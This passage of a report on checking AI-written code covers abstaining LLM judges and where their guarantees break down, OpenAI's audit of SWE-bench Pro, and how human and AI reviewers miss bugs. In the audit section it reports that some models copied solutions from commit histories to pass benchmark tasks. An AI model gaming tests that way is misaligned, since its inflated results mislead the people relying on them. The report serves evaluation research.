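GPT-4-turbo agreed with people on only about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs when it judged all of them. The cascade reached 85% by leaving more than a third undecided. People also found the undecided pairs harder. On average, 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on those pairs, compared with 90.2% on the decided pairs.

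The savings depend on the settings. At a target of 80%, a cascade with one simulated annotator cost about a fifth as much as asking GPT-4-turbo once about every pair. With five simulated annotators and a target of 85%, it cost almost three times as much. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) instead sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, and decides more items than if it abstained right away.

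### Where the guarantee fails

The guarantee covers the disagreement rate across all decided items, not the miss rate β. When few changes are broken, even a verifier that passes everything can meet a 90% agreement target. A team using the method for code therefore needs a separate limit on the share of passed changes that are broken.

The proof also assumes that the calibration set and later work come from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on responses from one group of models and testing on responses from another. The method still met its target in at least 90% of runs, but at the 85% target it decided 55.4% of the pairs instead of 63.2%. However, both groups came from Chatbot Arena, so the users and their questions were similar.

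A larger change could be worse. *SCOPE* (2026), a later method for comparing responses, cites evidence that judges' confidence is sensitive to such shifts, and *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites work in which similar guarantees failed on new data unless someone verified them again. A stronger generator is a likely cause of such a shift, because model checkers miss more of its mistakes. After upgrading the generator, the team should label new items and reset the threshold.

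The method can also fail when items are not independent. In *Certified Selective Automation of LLM Agent Evaluation*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied judges that decide whether an agent completed its task. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so 520 attempts at 13 command-line tasks held about as much information as 30 independent ones. On a set of 32 web tasks, the standard method let the judge decide 98% of the attempts, with its error rate supposedly limited to 20%. When the researchers repeatedly drew new samples of tasks, the error rate exceeded that limit in 17.5% of the samples, instead of the 5% the method is meant to allow.

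Their remedy is to resample whole tasks when setting the threshold. The standard method clearly failed on only that one dataset and worked in their simulations, so the problem may be limited to cases with few tasks and many similar attempts, such as when a coding agent makes ten attempts at each issue.

Gan and colleagues set separate thresholds for passing and rejecting work. The guarantee was rarely achievable for passes, so the method mostly saved people from reviewing failures. On code repair, where hidden tests decided the outcome, their judge could not safely decide anything because the record of the agent's work didn't show whether the repair was right. The method therefore helps little with the verdicts that cause missed failures in code.

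### The SWE-bench Pro audit

In July 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had previously recommended, using automated checks and human review to examine whether the tasks and their tests were sound. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter used each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts at it to flag 286 tasks. Only those tasks went on to two separate reviews. In one, agents based on Codex searched the project's code, ran tests and investigated the failed attempts. After the agents had made several independent passes, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. This review identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

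In the other review, five experienced software engineers examined each flagged task. They judged it from the task description, the tests and the reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and escalated disagreements and uncertain cases. They found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%. OpenAI finally estimated that about 30% of tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

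The two reviews agreed on the kind of problem, such as overly strict tests or incomplete instructions, in 74% of cases. This figure doesn't measure agreement on whether a task was broken. "Not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task, which suggests that they mostly added to the agents' findings instead of overturning them.

The engineers and the agent review differed most on weak tests, meaning tests that wrong work could pass. The engineers chose these as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. If the engineers were right, a team that relied on the agents would have missed more than half of those tasks.

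The high pass rate was a warning sign. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved all the sound tasks and only those would score 70%, so a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

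The audit's main weakness is that nobody reviewed the 445 tasks the filter didn't flag, so the filter's miss rate is unknown. In *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one person claims to have audited the whole set and found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range covers only tasks whose tests reject correct work, so it doesn't measure how many test gaps the filter missed.

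### What human reviewers miss

METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had already merged, so people are not a perfect standard. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviewers on 1,000 code changes from public projects, each with a bug that people later confirmed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, but the researchers chose this even split, so 50% is not a general miss rate.

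The best AI reviewer, based on Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its top five comments in 71.9% of the changes. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Together, people and the AI reviewer found 82.1% of the bugs; they would have found about 86% if their misses had been independent. By the earlier formula, φ is about 0.17, well below the value for Kohli's panel of models, although the two measurements are not directly comparable.

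People were better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, while the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs. The AI reviewers did worse on large changes, on bugs that weren't visible in the changed lines, and on two private companywide repositories. Yang and colleagues recommend putting more human and automated review effort into complex changes. They did not measure false alarms, but Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change, so a developer may have to read several irrelevant ones to find the bug.

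People also tend to follow automated feedback. In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed code, sometimes starting from an automated review. When they did, they adopted 89% of the issues it listed and focused on the code it flagged. They found more trivial issues but did not find more of the severe ones, and they saved no time. The 89% alone doesn't prove that they trusted the review too much, because adopting a valid comment is not a mistake. The greater danger is that a reviewer will skip code that has no comments.

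In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers said they check whether AI comments are valid. But checking the comments won't reveal a fault that the AI overlooked.

### Fatigue and limited capacity

Reviewers may also become less accurate as they tire. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi et al., 2025) lists fatigue among the weaknesses of human evaluation. It also cites a survey in which 84% of software engineering researchers called such evaluation problematic, mainly because of the time, expertise and money it takes.

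*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) looked for a decline in accuracy among 2,571 people who had each labeled 200 simple images. Only 18 were more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half than in the first. Large drops may be more common among code reviewers, whose work is much harder and who work for longer than it takes to label 200 images.

Heavy workloads are a better-documented problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many changes to handle. The share of changes with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Most of the extra reviews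 were approvals without comment.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this measure misses faults that nobody noticed or that developers fixed in another way. A reviewer may approve a change without comment after reading it carefully or without reading it at all, so a team that counts such approvals as human checks may overestimate its protection.

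*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a weaker pattern in public AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting the contributors, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI code.

If reviewers can't handle every case the escalation rule selects, they should start with the changes where a review prevents the largest expected loss. In the earlier example, a passing change that the model reviewer objects to has an expected loss of 15.6% × 20 hours, or about 3 hours, if it merges. The same conflict in payment code would have an expected loss of 31 hours, so reviewers should look at it first.

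### What a reviewer should see

A reviewer needs enough evidence to reach an independent decision. For a disputed change, this includes:

- the original requirement and the full code change
- the raw test log, with exit codes, the commit tested and every attempt
- the input that caused the disagreement, with the expected and actual outputs
- the model's objection, after the reviewer has formed a first opinion

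A summary written by a model is a poor substitute for the requirement, because an error in it can mislead everyone who relies on it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an agent could link a small change to the wrong issue, leading later agents to write a wrong summary and the system to choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

When conflicting signals are escalated to a human reviewer, it is best to leave out the code author's job level. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), developers rated four code samples with randomly assigned labels for the author's job level and use of AI. The job level influenced their ratings, but the AI label did not.

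### Reviewing some unanimous passes

If people review only disagreements, they never see the faults that every verifier missed. In the example with independent errors, reviewing every passing change that the model objects to would reveal at most 14 of the 20 faults that the tests missed. With correlated errors (φ = 0.39), it would reveal about 3. In the record of resolved conflicts, the share of objections that were right would fall from 15.6% to 5.6%. But that share would also fall if the tests missed fewer faults, so the team couldn't tell from the record alone that 17 broken changes had passed every verifier.

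Some unanimous passes therefore need a random review, even though the escalation rule usually implies that reviewing any one of them is not worth the time. Under the correlated errors above, about 2.3% of unanimous passes are broken, so reviewing 100 of them would reveal two or three faults. If the errors were independent, it would probably reveal one or none. One batch is only a rough guide, but several would show whether the verifiers tend to miss the same faults.

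The weighting in Kim's two-stage design also works only if every item has some chance of human review, because no weight can make up for a group without any human ratings. The team can still review conflicts far more often than other items, as long as it records each item's chance of review.

The same approach would have helped with SWE-bench Pro. If the engineers had also reviewed 100 random tasks from the 445 that the filter passed and found all of them sound, OpenAI could have said with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the 445, or about 13 tasks, were broken.

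Random reviews are most useful when reviewers don't know which changes are in dispute, because they may read a change less carefully if they know every verifier has approved it. The team can mix unanimous passes with disputed changes and hide the verdicts until the reviewer has decided. Adding a few known-bad cases to the same queue would also measure the reviewers' miss rate, which the team needs for the escalation rule.
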